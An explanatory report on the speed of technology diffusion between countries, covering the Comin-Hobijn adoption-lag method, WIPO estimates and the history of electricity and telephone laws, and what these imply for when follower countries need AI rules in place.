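# How fast new technologies spread between countries, and when AI rules must be in place

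## Why the speed of spread decides when rules are needed

Technology diffusion is the spread of an invention from the people who first make it to the firms, households and countries that later use it. For most of the past two centuries it was slow. The telegraph took almost fifty years on average to reach countries around the world, and the car about 36, according to *How do new technologies diffuse?*, a chapter in the 2026 report of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and copyright. A government that receives a technology this late can watch its effects elsewhere and have its own laws ready before it arrives.

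Artificial intelligence (AI) may spread before governments can make rules for it. People in almost every country had tried the chatbot ChatGPT within days of its release in November 2022, while laws usually take years to make.

### General-purpose technologies and frontier AI

Most inventions change one trade or household chore, but a few, which economists call general-purpose technologies, change much of the economy. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) describes three characteristics of these technologies, first proposed by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg: they spread to most sectors, they keep improving and so keep lowering costs for their users, and they make it easier to invent and produce other things. The usual examples are steam, electricity, the internal combustion engine and information technology.

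The category has no clear boundary, since most technologies have each of its defining features to some degree. Technologies within it also differ. In the United States, for example, electricity spread across more industries than computers later did, but the price of computing fell at least a hundred times faster than the price of electricity had.

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with contributions from more than 100 experts, uses the term for particularly capable general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many kinds of task. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines frontier AI by what it can do, with no fixed threshold for model size or training compute. On either definition, a model at the frontier this year will soon fall behind it, although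 its capabilities will not change. People writing rules about a danger therefore need to track when a given level of capability reaches a country. The leading developers may be well past that level by then.

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) calls AI "the next great general-purpose technology". Such technologies keep improving and spread widely. AI models are plainly improving, but how far AI will spread is not yet known, so the label is partly a forecast.

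### Leading and follower countries

A leading country is one where a technology is invented or first sold. A follower country receives it from elsewhere. For frontier AI, the leading countries are mainly the United States and China. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, counts notable models, which the research organisation Epoch AI selects for technical advance, historical importance or citations. In 2025 the United States produced 50, China 30 and South Korea 5, while Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom produced one each. Microsoft found that only seven countries had a model among the world's top 200, and that the United States and China together host 86% of the world's data centre capacity.

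Nearly all of the 193 UN member states are followers in frontier AI. A few, such as South Korea, France and Israel, build their own models but still receive the strongest ones from abroad, so they count as followers too.

A follower country can use a technology more than the country that developed it. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 70.1% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI in the first quarter of 2026, against 31.3% in the United States. The Emirates are not among the seven countries with a top model. A follower can therefore face the effects of mass use before the country that made the product does, and have no example to copy.

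### What "arrival" can mean

People who say that a technology has reached a country may have any of three events in mind.

The earliest is usually first use, when somebody in the country uses the technology at all. The adoption lag is the number of years from an invention to its first recorded use in a country, and the figures for the telegraph and the car are averages of such lags. For an online AI product the lag can be close to zero, and some rules have to work from the moment of first use. In January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexually explicit images of women and children without their consent. Malaysia and Indonesia became the first countries to cut off access, over a single weekend (Berry, 2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*). A few users with bad intentions were enough to cause the harm, and protection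 depended on a regulator that already had the power to block a service.

Widespread use can come long after a technology first appears. Adoption tends to follow an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off. The economist Zvi Griliches documented this pattern in 1957 for hybrid corn in the United States. The start is slow partly because people wait to see how the first users fare. Electricity took decades to spread even in the United States, the leading country. Edison invented his light bulb in 1879, but Jovanovic and Rousseau date the American electric era from 1894, when electricity supplied about one percent of the power in the median manufacturing industry, to about 1929, when adoption levelled off.

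Rules about effects that depend on how many people use a technology, such as those on jobs or public debate, can wait for this second event. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms and search engines, applies its strictest duties only to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission placed ChatGPT in that class in August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). By then ChatGPT had been on the market for three years and nine months.

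The last event is the ability to run or build the technology at home, and running it comes far sooner than building it. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but anyone can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters ("weights") the developer has published, and run it on their own computers. Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody can recall the weights after release, and that users can remove the safeguards far more easily than they can with a closed model. Blocking a website, as Indonesia and Malaysia did, doesn't stop people from using a copy on a private hard disk, because that copy no longer depends on a foreign supplier.

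Rules for this third event have to bind the people who run or build strong models inside the country. South Korea has such rules. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that the country's AI law, in force since 22 January 2026, covers high-impact AI, transparency for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) and safety obligations for high-performance AI. Parts of the same law can therefore be needed at different times. The duty to be open about AI-made content matters as soon as Koreans use a foreign chatbot, whereas the safety duties matter most once somebody in Korea develops or operates a very strong model.

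### What counts as a rule

For working out dates, a rule is an enforceable requirement on a company or a person. It can be a national law, an international agreement or a law in the country that makes the technology. The AI strategies that many governments have published don't count, because they only state what a government intends to do.

A national law needs a body with the staff and powers to apply it. It can also apply to foreign firms that want to sell in the country. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a United States government page for exporters, advises American companies to check that they comply before they launch in Korea. By contrast, Japan's 2025 AI law promotes research and use, calls for a basic plan and sets up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister, according to Stanford HAI. A headquarters like this coordinates policy rather than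 policing suppliers.

International agreements depend on other governments, and past ones have been slow. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), the Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons ten years after their first large-scale use in 1915, and the full convention came in 1993, 78 years after that first use. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took from 1945 to 1968. The paper conjectures that AI will leave less time, but concedes that it is comparing observed intervals with one that has not yet ended. In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly approved a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. Both exist to inform and coordinate, and neither can give orders to companies.

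The remaining option is a rule in the producing country. In September 2025 California, home to several of the leading AI companies, passed a law requiring developers of large models to disclose their safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. A rule like this can act on a model before anyone abroad has it, and for open-weight models that is the only stage at which a single decision covers every copy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, warned that the chance to set up effective governance "may not remain open indefinitely". But follower countries have no say in whether the producing country keeps its rules. In December 2025 a United States executive order set out to curb state AI laws, and any government elsewhere that had been relying on California's law had no vote on the matter.

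### The window

A government that knows roughly when a technology will arrive, and how long it needs to prepare a rule, can work out how long it may wait. Build time is the number of years from the decision to make a rule until a body can enforce it. The window is what remains of the lag after that:

window = lag − build time

The lag is the time from the technology's release in the leading country to whichever arrival the rule concerns. In an invented example, a technology comes out in 2030 and reaches a follower country 20 years later, in 2050. If the rule takes 5 years to build, the window for starting is 20 − 5 = 15 years, so the government is in time if it starts by 2045.

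If the lag shortens to 2 years and the build time stays at 5, the window is 2 − 5 = −3 years. For the rule to be in force when the technology arrives in 2032, work on it must start in 2027, three years before release. A government that starts on the day of release will have its rule in force in 2035, three years after the technology arrives.

A government can influence both the build time and the lag, but it has more control over the build time. When Indonesia blocked Grok, it in effect delayed the first arrival. Blocking works for a service that foreign companies run on their own computers, but not for model weights that people have already downloaded.

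Whether the window is positive or negative also determines how much a government can learn before it acts. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may lock in measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. An older version, named after the technology scholar David Collingridge, is the Collingridge dilemma: a technology is easiest to steer before anyone knows its effects, and hard to change once they are clear. A 15-year window makes the problem much easier for a country that adopts later, because its government can first see what happens in the leading countries. Even then, what it learns may be out of date, since the AI that eventually arrives will probably differ from the AI it observed. With a window of −3 years, the government has no earlier experience to learn from, so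 it has to base its rules on forecasts or write them so broadly that the details of the technology matter little.

In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study that questioned a panel of experts on European AI policy, most respondents thought AI development would outpace governments' capacity to regulate over the next decade. One disagreed with the premise, arguing that regulation exists to set out the values technologies must fit, so it doesn't have to keep up with each new product. The EU's Digital Services Act gives this view some support. The EU adopted it in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, and the Commission later applied it to ChatGPT by classing the chatbot as a search engine. Courts can also apply older laws to new technologies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites the prosecution of Robert Morris, who released a self-copying program on the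 early internet in 1988, to show that a lack of formal governance does not mean a lack of oversight. A negative window therefore does the most damage where general law doesn't already cover the harm and governments need a new power or a specialist body, such as one able to test a model before release.

### Decades or months

When follower countries need AI rules therefore depends on the lag, and there are two serious views of how long it will be. One is that frontier AI will spread over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Using AI well takes electricity, internet connections, skills and reorganised workplaces, and many countries are short of all of these. Microsoft estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI. Only 12% of Africans had access to 5G mobile networks in 2023, against 74% of Europeans, according to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property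 Report 2026* (2026). Some recent technologies also spread slowly, such as electric cars, which need charging stations and stronger grids. If this view is right, most follower governments have plenty of time and would do well to let others make the early mistakes.

The other view is that frontier AI will spread within months. It runs on phones, computers and networks that people already own, and many of the tools cost little or nothing. The United States accounted for more than 70% of the traffic to generative AI services at launch and about 25% a month later. Adoption lags had already been shrinking, from almost fifty years for the telegraph to under twenty for the mobile phone and a few years for 3G and 4G. If AI continues the trend, each new release will reach a country before an ordinary legislature can pass rules for it, so the government needs to work on rules for models before they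 are built.

The best evidence that AI spreads quickly, such as traffic figures from ChatGPT's first weeks, is about first use, while the best evidence that it spreads slowly, such as missing power lines and skills, is about widespread use. Both views could be right about the same country, which would then get the power to block a harmful service three years too late and pass a law on mass unemployment fifteen years too early.

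## How the lag between countries is measured

Few countries recorded when someone there first sent a telegram or drove a car. Even where the date is known, one imported car is poor evidence that a country has adopted the technology. Economists therefore estimate the lags, almost fifty years for the telegraph and 36 for the car, from how use of each technology grew afterwards.

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn developed the method and published it in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010). *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) extended it from the timing of adoption to the amount of use. In work for WIPO in 2026, the economists Carsten Fink, Mercedes Menéndez and Julio Raffo applied it to newer technologies.

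Earlier researchers, following Griliches's work on hybrid corn, measured the share of potential users who had adopted a technology. That requires data on individual firms or households, which exist for few technologies and few countries. Comin and Hobijn instead used national totals of equipment, such as the tonnage of steamships or the number of cars, and of output, such as kilowatt-hours of electricity. These totals rise both when more people adopt a technology and when each person uses more of it, so they don't follow an S-shaped curve and level off as the share of adopters does.

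The totals come from the Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology (CHAT) data set, which covers 104 technologies in 161 countries over two centuries. It has many gaps, so each study uses only technologies that have data for a wide range of countries and for the early years of use.

### The diffusion equation

When Comin and Mestieri (2010), in *An Intensive Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, plotted land-line phone calls relative to national income for six countries, from the United States to Burkina Faso, the result looked roughly like one curve drawn six times and slid sideways and up or down. The method turns that impression into an equation. In the form that Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, a draft of the later article, fitted to the data, it is:

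m = β₁ + y + β₂t + β₃[(μ − 1) ln(t − τ − D) − (1 − α)(y − l)] + ε

- m is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in a country in year t.
- y is the logarithm of the country's total income. It enters with a coefficient of one, so that an economy twice the size wants twice as much of the technology, other things equal.
- y − l is the logarithm of income per person. Wages are higher in richer countries, which makes it dearer to produce things with the technology. The weight 1 − α is the share of income that goes to labour, which the economists set at 0.7.
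- β₂t is a steady trend, the same in every country, that stands for falling prices and better quality.
- τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag, so t − τ − D is the number of years since the technology arrived in the country.
- μ depends on how easily one version of the technology can stand in for another. Comin and Hobijn took a value of 1.3 from research on firms' price markups.
- β₃ scales the whole bracket. It differs between technologies but not between countries.
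- β₁ is a constant for one technology in one country, and sets the height of the curve.
- ε is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

The equation includes the logarithm of the years since arrival because a technology comes in many versions, and each new version adds less than the one before. A fourth kind of tractor helps a country far more than a three-hundred-and-first. Use therefore grows quickly just after arrival and then more slowly, until the only growth left comes from the steady trend and rising income.

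Comin and Mestieri's 2017 paper adds a term for changes over time that affect all technologies in a country at once. Most countries have too little data to estimate this term separately, so the paper uses one set of decade-by-decade effects for 17 Western countries and another for all other countries.

### Telling a late start from low use

If two countries differ only in the lag D, and D is 30 years longer in one, the term t − τ − D reaches any given value 30 years later in that country. The part of its curve that depends on this term has the same shape as the other country's but is shifted 30 years to the right.

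The move also changes the curve's slope in any given year. The logarithm of the years since arrival grows at a rate of 1/(t − τ − D), which is 10% a year after 10 years, 2% after 50 and 1% after 100. The more sharply a country's growth is still slowing, the more recently the technology must have arrived. Economists can therefore estimate the arrival date even when their data begin some years later, provided the data cover part of the period when growth was still slowing sharply.

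Low use lowers a country's curve without changing its slope. If a country always has half as much of a technology as another country with the same income and starting date, its β₁ is lower by ln 2, or about 0.69, and its curve lies that far below the other one in every year. Researchers can therefore estimate the lag from the bend of the curve and the intensity of use from its height.

The gap from a late start shrinks over time, but the gap from low use lasts. Suppose one country begins using a technology 30 years after another. Ten years after the later country begins, the logarithms of the two countries' years of use differ by ln 40 − ln 10, or 1.39. A century after it begins, they differ by ln 130 − ln 100, or 0.26.

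Technologies are measured in different units, such as tonnes of steel and numbers of computers, so Comin and Mestieri compared each country's intensity of use with the average of the 17 Western countries. They first corrected for the part of the gap caused by the technology arriving later. The average for non-Western countries was 47% of the Western level, and WIPO later found 53% for developing economies.

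### Steamships in four countries

The 2008 draft includes a worked example with four countries. It uses the gross tonnage of steam and motor merchant ships as its measure and 1788, the year of the first American patent for a steamboat design, as the invention date. Comin and Hobijn first estimated β₂ and β₃ by fitting the equation to the United States, whose data they trusted most. They then held those two values fixed and looked for the β₁ and D that best fit each of the other countries.

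| Country | Estimated arrival | Lag from 1788 (years) | Fit (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1813 | 25 | 0.95 |
| Argentina | 1868 | 80 | 0.96 |
| Japan | 1901 | 113 | 0.14 |
| Nigeria | 1959 | 171 | 0.85 |

The American curve is already quite flat in the earliest figures, which suggests an early start. Argentina's is steeper in most years, and Japan's is steeper still. If these arrival dates are right, by 1980 the technology had been in the United States for 167 years and in Nigeria for 21, so the logarithm of years since arrival was rising by about 0.006 a year in the United States and 0.048 a year in Nigeria.

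Japan's curve also lies above Argentina's. On this measure, Japan started later but had more shipping for its stage of adoption.

The last column of the table gives the share of the variation that the equation accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit. Japan's score is low because the Second World War destroyed almost all of its merchant fleet, and the equation has no term for such a loss.

The adoption lag is the closest measure of first use in this literature, but it is based on the date at which a country's growth curve appears to begin. None of the arrival dates is therefore the date of a voyage. Comin and Hobijn interpret 1813, for example, as the starting year that matches the American pattern on average over the whole period.

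The lags also start from the invention, so they include the leading country's own delay. Argentina was 55 years behind the United States, Japan 88 and Nigeria 146. A government working out its window needs these smaller lags, because the window starts when the technology comes out in the leading country.

### The usage lag

*World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) uses a simpler measure that doesn't need the equation. A country's usage lag for a technology on a given date is the number of years since the United States last had the same level of use per person. Uruguay produced as much electricity per person in 1990 as the United States did in 1949, so its usage lag was 41 years. Spain had about as many personal computers per person in 2002 as the United States had in 1989, a lag of 13 years.

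Where the American figures have gaps, the economists draw a straight line between the two nearest observations. Suppose the United States had 10 machines per thousand people in 1950 and 20 in 1960, and another country had 15 in 1990. The United States would have reached 15 in about 1955, so the usage lag would be 35 years.

This method needs data over many years for only one country, and it gives the lag in years for every technology. Comin and colleagues calculated the lags for ten technologies across 185 countries. The average correlation between lags for different technologies was 0.79, so a country far behind in one technology was usually far behind in the others.

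The usage lag combines when a technology arrives and how much it is used, which the equation separates. A country that received a technology in the same year as the United States but always used it sparingly could have an adoption lag of zero and a usage lag of decades. The usage lag is the better guide for rules about mass use, and the adoption lag for rules that must work as soon as the technology arrives.

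Neither measure dates the ability to build a technology at home. The shipping figures count a country's fleet, wherever its ships came from.

The usage lag is awkward for new technologies for two reasons. First, it depends on the United States being ahead. In 2002, 32 of 145 countries had more mobile phones per person than the United States, and the calculation gives them a lag of zero. Second, the lag cannot exceed the age of the technology, because American use is zero at the invention date. Comin and colleagues found shorter usage lags for computers and mobile phones than for electricity and cars, but thought it too early to tell whether that was only because the newer technologies were young. Any usage lag for chatbots today would have the same problem.

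### Choosing when the clock starts

The length of an adoption lag depends on the date chosen for the invention. Mobile phones date from 1973, when Martin Cooper of Motorola made a call on a portable handset, and the internet from 1983, when its present communication standard came into use. WIPO dates 4G networks from their commercial launch in Norway in 2009. Counting from a demonstration instead of a launch adds the years that engineers needed to turn the technology into a product. This may explain some of the difference between the long lags of older technologies and the short lags of 3G and 4G.

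Synthetic fibre shows how much the choice of invention date can affect the measured lag. Comin and Mestieri put its invention in 1931 and found an average lag of 29 years in 45 countries, while WIPO put it in 1924 and found 37 years in 46 countries.

WIPO measures the lag for electric cars from a 1973 General Motors prototype and finds an average of 37 years, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of only one year. Nearly every country in the sample therefore "adopted" electric cars in about 2010, which is also the first year of the data. The average lag mostly measures how long electric cars took to become a product people would buy, rather than how far one country trailed another.

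Changing the invention date doesn't affect the differences between countries, because every lag changes by the same amount. The 55-year gap between the United States and Argentina would be the same if the steamship's invention were dated to 1800.

### One lag for each country and technology

In the underlying model, D is the age of the newest version of a technology in use in a country. This age can change over time. For example, a country might get its first steamships a century late and then buy the latest designs as soon as shipyards offer them. But the data vary too little to trace such changes, so the economists assume a constant lag for each technology in each country.

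Comin and Hobijn assume that the lag stays constant, and they regard this as the most important possible source of bias in their estimates. If the true lag changed, their estimate would be biased towards the lag when the technology arrived, because that is when the curve bends most. This assumption could matter a good deal for AI, since developers release new models every few months and a country may get some versions much sooner than others.

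### Estimates that the economists discard

The method often fails. In their 2008 draft, Comin and Hobijn kept 836 of the 1,278 country-technology pairs with enough data (65%). Comin and Mestieri kept 1,189 of 1,841 (65%), and WIPO kept 1,275 of 2,233 (57%).

An estimate fails the plausibility test if it puts a technology's arrival well before its invention. The draft and WIPO allow ten years for error. Comin and Mestieri allow 20 years for a technology invented in 1800 and five for one invented in 2000, because early records are worse. These allowances mean that a few of the lags that pass are slightly negative.

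Comin and Hobijn found three causes of implausible dates:

- In some countries the figures are so erratic that the bend disappears, and the best-fitting curve is a flat one with a start far in the past.
- In others, including some African countries after decolonisation or civil war, use sped up over time when the equation requires it to slow down.
- Elsewhere the records begin long after the technology arrived, when the curve is nearly straight.

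An estimate is also rejected if it is too imprecise, which in the two later studies means that the lag is not statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5% level. This filter is sensible for the spinning machine or the railway but questionable for a technology that spreads fast. A true lag of one or two years is hard to tell from zero, so the rule will tend to remove the quickest adopters, which would make the average lag too long.

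Missing data probably make the average lag look too short. WIPO has figures for 29.5 of its 31 technologies in the average advanced economy, but for only 12.4 in the average African country. Screening widens this gap in coverage, because about 69% of country-technology pairs from advanced economies pass it, compared with about 54% of the rest. Comin and Hobijn warn that average lags for poor countries may look shorter than they were, because usable estimates are often missing for the older technologies, which these countries tended to adopt most slowly.

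It is hard to say which of these errors is larger. Neither WIPO nor Comin and Mestieri try to fill in the missing pairs.

### How well the results hold up

Comin and Mestieri checked their lags by re-estimating them under different assumptions. The most important assumption is that the bend of the curve (β₃) is the same in every country, because all the starting dates depend on it. When they let it vary, they could not reject a common value in 94% of cases. The new lags had a correlation above 0.9 with the originals. Within a single technology, though, the median correlation was 0.78, so the order in which countries adopted any one technology is less certain than the overall pattern.

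They also let demand for technology rise faster than income. The data supported this, with an estimated coefficient between 1.6 and 2 instead of the assumed value of one. The lags barely changed, however, and their correlation with the original estimates was 0.95. The correlation was 0.96 when they split the non-Western countries into four income groups. Some technologies fall out of use, as the telegraph did after the telephone, so they also tried cutting off the data once use in the leading country began to decline, which gave a correlation of 0.94.

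The results were weakest when μ was estimated from the data instead of fixed in advance. The correlation was 0.86 for the lags but only 0.57 for the intensity of use, so the intensity figures for individual countries are less reliable than the lags.

These results are reassuring, but a correlation only shows whether lags keep their relative positions. If every lag were ten years too long, the correlation would still be perfect. Comin and Mestieri also concede that they can't rule out some other influence, specific to one technology in one country, that bends the curve the same way a late start would.

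In the 2008 draft, Comin and Hobijn tested their procedure on 40 years of artificial computer data, which they generated from the equation with lags they had chosen. The procedure recovered the lags to within about two weeks on average. This is good evidence that the arithmetic works when the equation is true, but the test doesn't show whether real countries follow the equation. The fit to actual data is more useful for that. In Comin and Mestieri's sample, the equation accounts for about 65% of the variation that remains after removing the common trends.

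### The average lags

| Study | Technologies | Countries | Average lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comin and Hobijn, 2008 draft | 15 | 166 | 47 |
| Comin and Hobijn, 2010 article | 15 | 166 | 45 |
| Comin and Mestieri | 25 | 139 | 42 |
| WIPO | 31 | 139 | 41 |

People still often quote a figure of 47 years, which comes from the draft of Comin and Hobijn's article. A Harvard blog post, *Technology Diffusion Study by Diego A. Comin and Bart Hobijn* (2008), reported it in April of that year. The published article gives 45 years, which is the figure to cite.

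The four studies agree closely, but they are not independent, because they share a method and much of their data. Each average gives every country-technology pair the same weight, so a pair from Luxembourg counts as much as one from China.

More than half of the pairs that WIPO started with concern technologies from before 1900, and a few very long lags raise the average. The median estimate is 36 years, and the average lag for a single technology ranges from 2 years for 4G to 119 years for steam and motor ships.

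The average lag of 41 years is a poor guess for any particular technology. In WIPO's data, differences between technologies alone account for 58% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries alone account for 28%. A forecaster would therefore learn about twice as much from knowing the technology as from knowing the country.

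## Electricity and the telephone

People who expect AI to take decades to spread usually cite electricity and the telephone. Alexander Graham Bell invented the telephone in 1876, and in 1882 Thomas Edison began lighting Pearl Street in New York from a central generator. Both needed a wire to every user. On average, they took about half a century to reach a country.

### The estimated lags

The table compares WIPO's estimates with earlier ones from Comin and Mestieri. Lags are in years from 1882 for electricity and 1876 for the telephone.

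| Technology | Study | Countries | Mean | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | WIPO | 73 | 49 | 19 | 54 | 71 |
| Electricity | Comin and Mestieri | 75 | 47 | 16 | 49 | 71 |
| Telephone | WIPO | 49 | 51 | 1 | 54 | 92 |
| Telephone | Comin and Mestieri | 54 | 49 | 4 | 52 | 92 |

According to WIPO's figures, electricity had reached a tenth of countries by 1901, half by 1936 and nine-tenths by 1953. The telephone had reached half of the countries in its sample by 1930, but the slowest tenth did not get it until 1968 or later. The average lag is nearly the same for both technologies, but the telephone's lags vary much more, with a standard deviation of 34 years, compared with 21 for electricity. One likely reason is that a telephone service could start with a few instruments and a short line, while electricity needed a power station.

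These estimated dates are less reliable for the telephone than for electricity. WIPO had telephone data for 139 countries but got a usable estimate for only 49, compared with 73 of 118 for electricity. The telephone average leaves out almost two-thirds of the countries with data.

WIPO's video *Main Findings on the World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) gives a much shorter lag of 25 years for the telephone, along with four decades for the telegraph and seven years for the internet. It doesn't define these figures or give a source for them. The corresponding averages in WIPO's working paper are 51 years for both the telephone and the telegraph, and 6 years for the internet.

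Rounding can't explain the difference between 51 and 25 years, and the median is longer still, at 54. The video may use an average over rich countries alone, which would be shorter, but a mistake would explain the number equally well. WIPO's summaries are imprecise elsewhere too. The executive summary of its *World Intellectual Property Report* (2026) gives "around four decades" for the telegraph, while the first chapter gives almost 50 years. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, the economists who made the estimates, repeated a figure of about 50 years for both the telegraph and the telephone two months after the video came out, in *Does technology spread faster than ever before?* (2026), so that is the figure to use.

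### How much countries used after arrival

Developing countries also used less of both technologies once they had them. WIPO reports intensity of use as a logarithm, with the average advanced economy at zero. The averages are −0.77 for electricity and −1.26 for the telephone, which convert to shares as follows:

- electricity: e^(−0.77) ≈ 0.46, or 46% of the rich-country level
- telephone: e^(−1.26) ≈ 0.28, or 28% of the rich-country level

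Comin and Mestieri's averages convert to 48% and 34%. Of the 31 technologies in WIPO's study, only cars and harvesters have a wider gap than the telephone. Telephone use is at most 7% of the rich-country level in the lowest tenth of countries and at least 95% in the highest tenth.

The shares of 46% and 28% are probably too high for developing countries, because the samples include some advanced economies, which raise the average. WIPO's overall figure of 53% for all 31 technologies has the same problem. Advanced economies supply 347 of the 1,275 estimates, and their average logarithm is zero by construction. Without them, the overall average logarithm falls from −0.62 to about −0.85, and the share falls from 53% to about 43%.

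The method also adjusts for income, so these shares exclude the part of the gap that comes from being poor. Gaps in use per person are wider. According to Comin and colleagues, in 1970 the countries more than 50 years behind the United States in electricity did not produce enough to keep one 60-watt bulb per person lit.

Their usage lags give the average country's distance behind the United States:

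| Technology | Year | Countries | Average usage lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1950 | 99 | 46 |
| Electricity | 1970 | 124 | 52 |
| Electricity | 1990 | 127 | 58 |
| Telephone lines | 1970 | 108 | 63 |

In 1970, the average country had about as many telephone lines per person as the United States had in 1907. The electricity lag grew by 12 years between 1950 and 1990. Some of that growth may come from countries joining the sample, but the figures don't show the average country catching up. Many countries never closed the gap in telephone lines, because mobile phones reached most of their people first.

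### Why it took so long

An electricity company has to pay for a power station and lines before it can sell anything. A line costs much the same to build whether it passes five customers or five hundred, so companies began in the centres of rich cities and worked outwards. Even in the United States, only about one farm in ten had electricity in the mid-1930s, though most city homes had had it for years. The federal government then lent money to rural cooperatives to build the lines that private companies would not. Poorer countries had the same problem with fewer paying customers, and most had to buy generators and cables abroad.

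Telephone companies had the same costs, and a telephone was also of little use until the people one wanted to call had one, so the first subscribers in any town got the least for their money. In many countries the state ran the only telephone service and invested little in it, and people who could afford a line waited years for one.

After the network arrived, households still needed wiring, lamps and a connection, and workshops needed motors. The World Bank (2026) found in its latest review of energy access that many households near a power line are still unconnected because they cannot afford the connection fee or the wiring.

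Factories took longest to benefit, and the economic historian Paul David explained why in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). David wanted to explain why American productivity had not risen after firms bought computers, and looked for a precedent in the dynamo, which generates electric current. In 1899, nearly two decades after Edison's first power station, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took roughly another twenty years to reach half.

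A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to every machine. Owners switched to electricity in stages:

1. They replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but left the work as it was.
2. They divided the machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a short shaft, so that a breakdown stopped only part of the plant.
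3. They put a separate motor on each machine and did away with the shafts.

The last stage brought the largest gains, because machines no longer had to stand in line with a shaft. Owners could put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. But this meant building or rebuilding a factory, and it was rarely profitable to scrap a steam-powered plant that still ran well, so many owners waited until the old one wore out.

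Productivity in American manufacturing grew about five percentage points faster in 1919–29 than in 1909–19, and David, quoted by Comin and colleagues, attributed roughly half of the acceleration to the spread of these motors. His estimate is hard to check, since assembly lines and mass production spread in the same decade and partly depended on the same motors. The timing is more certain. The surge came about forty years after the Pearl Street power station opened, in the country that led the technology.

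A follower country with few steam-powered factories had less to scrap and could in principle have built electric ones from the start. The estimated lags suggest that this advantage did not make up for the lack of money, customers and lines.

### People who still have no electricity

The World Bank and four other international agencies counted 655 million people still without electricity in 2024, about 8% of the world's population. More than 560 million of them live in sub-Saharan Africa. The share of people with access grew half as fast in 2024 as it had over the previous decade, and it would have to grow three times as fast to meet governments' goal of reaching everyone by 2030.

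Population growth accounts for much of the delay. In 2024, 89 million people gained electricity, but the number without it fell by only 11.5 million, according to SEforALL (2026), an organisation that promotes access to energy. Africa has connected 453 million people since 2010, but its population grew by 443 million over the same period (SEforALL, *Universal Energy Access*, 2026).

Energize's *Electricity access stagnates as Sub-Saharan Africa remains most affected* reports that the International Energy Agency counted 730 million people without electricity in the same year. The two counts differ by 75 million people, more than six years of progress at the 2024 rate.

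### International rules

Governments made their first international rules of this kind for the telegraph. Early lines stopped at the border, where a clerk wrote out each message and handed it to a colleague on the other side to send on. In 1865, twenty European states signed a convention in Paris that set common charges and procedures and made Morse code the standard. The convention also founded the International Telegraph Union, now the International Telecommunication Union. WIPO dates the telegraph to 1835 and puts its median lag at 49 years, so the union was founded 30 years after the invention and 19 years before the telegraph had reached half the countries in the sample.

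Rules for the telephone came much sooner after its invention. In 1885, nine years after Bell's telephone, the union's conference in Berlin added a few paragraphs on international calls, including how to charge for them. The union could act quickly because its members already met to revise their rules. The telephone did not reach half of the countries in WIPO's sample until 45 years later.

Electricity had no such body to build on. An international congress of electrical engineers in St Louis called for one in 1904, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) began work in London in 1906, 24 years after Pearl Street opened and 30 years before electricity had reached half of the countries. IEC standards are voluntary unless a government writes them into law or a contract.

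### National laws

The table compares national electricity laws with the spread of electricity in four follower countries. Figures in the last two columns are approximate, and "half of homes" means homes with electric light.

| Country | First public supply | National law | Half of homes | Years from law to half of homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1887 | 1911 | Early 1920s | 10 |
| Brazil | 1883 | 1934 | About 1970 | 35 |
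| South Africa | 1882 | 1922 | Mid-1990s | 70 |
| India | 1897 | 1910 | 1990s | 85 |

In all four countries, the law came 13 to 51 years after electricity was first used, but before its use was widespread. Brazil's law, the Water Code, put hydroelectric power under federal control. South Africa's created a public electricity company and a board to license suppliers. India's 1910 act, which replaced narrower laws, set out how companies could get a licence and what safety duties they had. In the 2001 census, 91 years later, 56% of Indian households used electricity for lighting.

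India's telephone law came even earlier in the technology's spread. The first exchanges opened in 1882, and the Indian Telegraph Act of 1885, which also covered telephones, allowed only the government and its licensees to run either service. In 1991, India still had fewer than one telephone line for every hundred people. Brazil took much longer to legislate, but its law also came before mass use. Telephones reached Rio de Janeiro in the late 1870s and the country passed its national telecommunications code in 1962, yet in the early 1990s only about one Brazilian household in five had a telephone.

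### Time to watch and copy

With lags this long, a government could wait to see which rules worked in other countries. Suppose a country received electricity in 1936, the median date, and needed ten years to pass a law and set up a body to enforce it. It could have waited 54 − 10 = 44 years, until 1926, before starting, and by then it would have had more than forty years of British and American experience to study.

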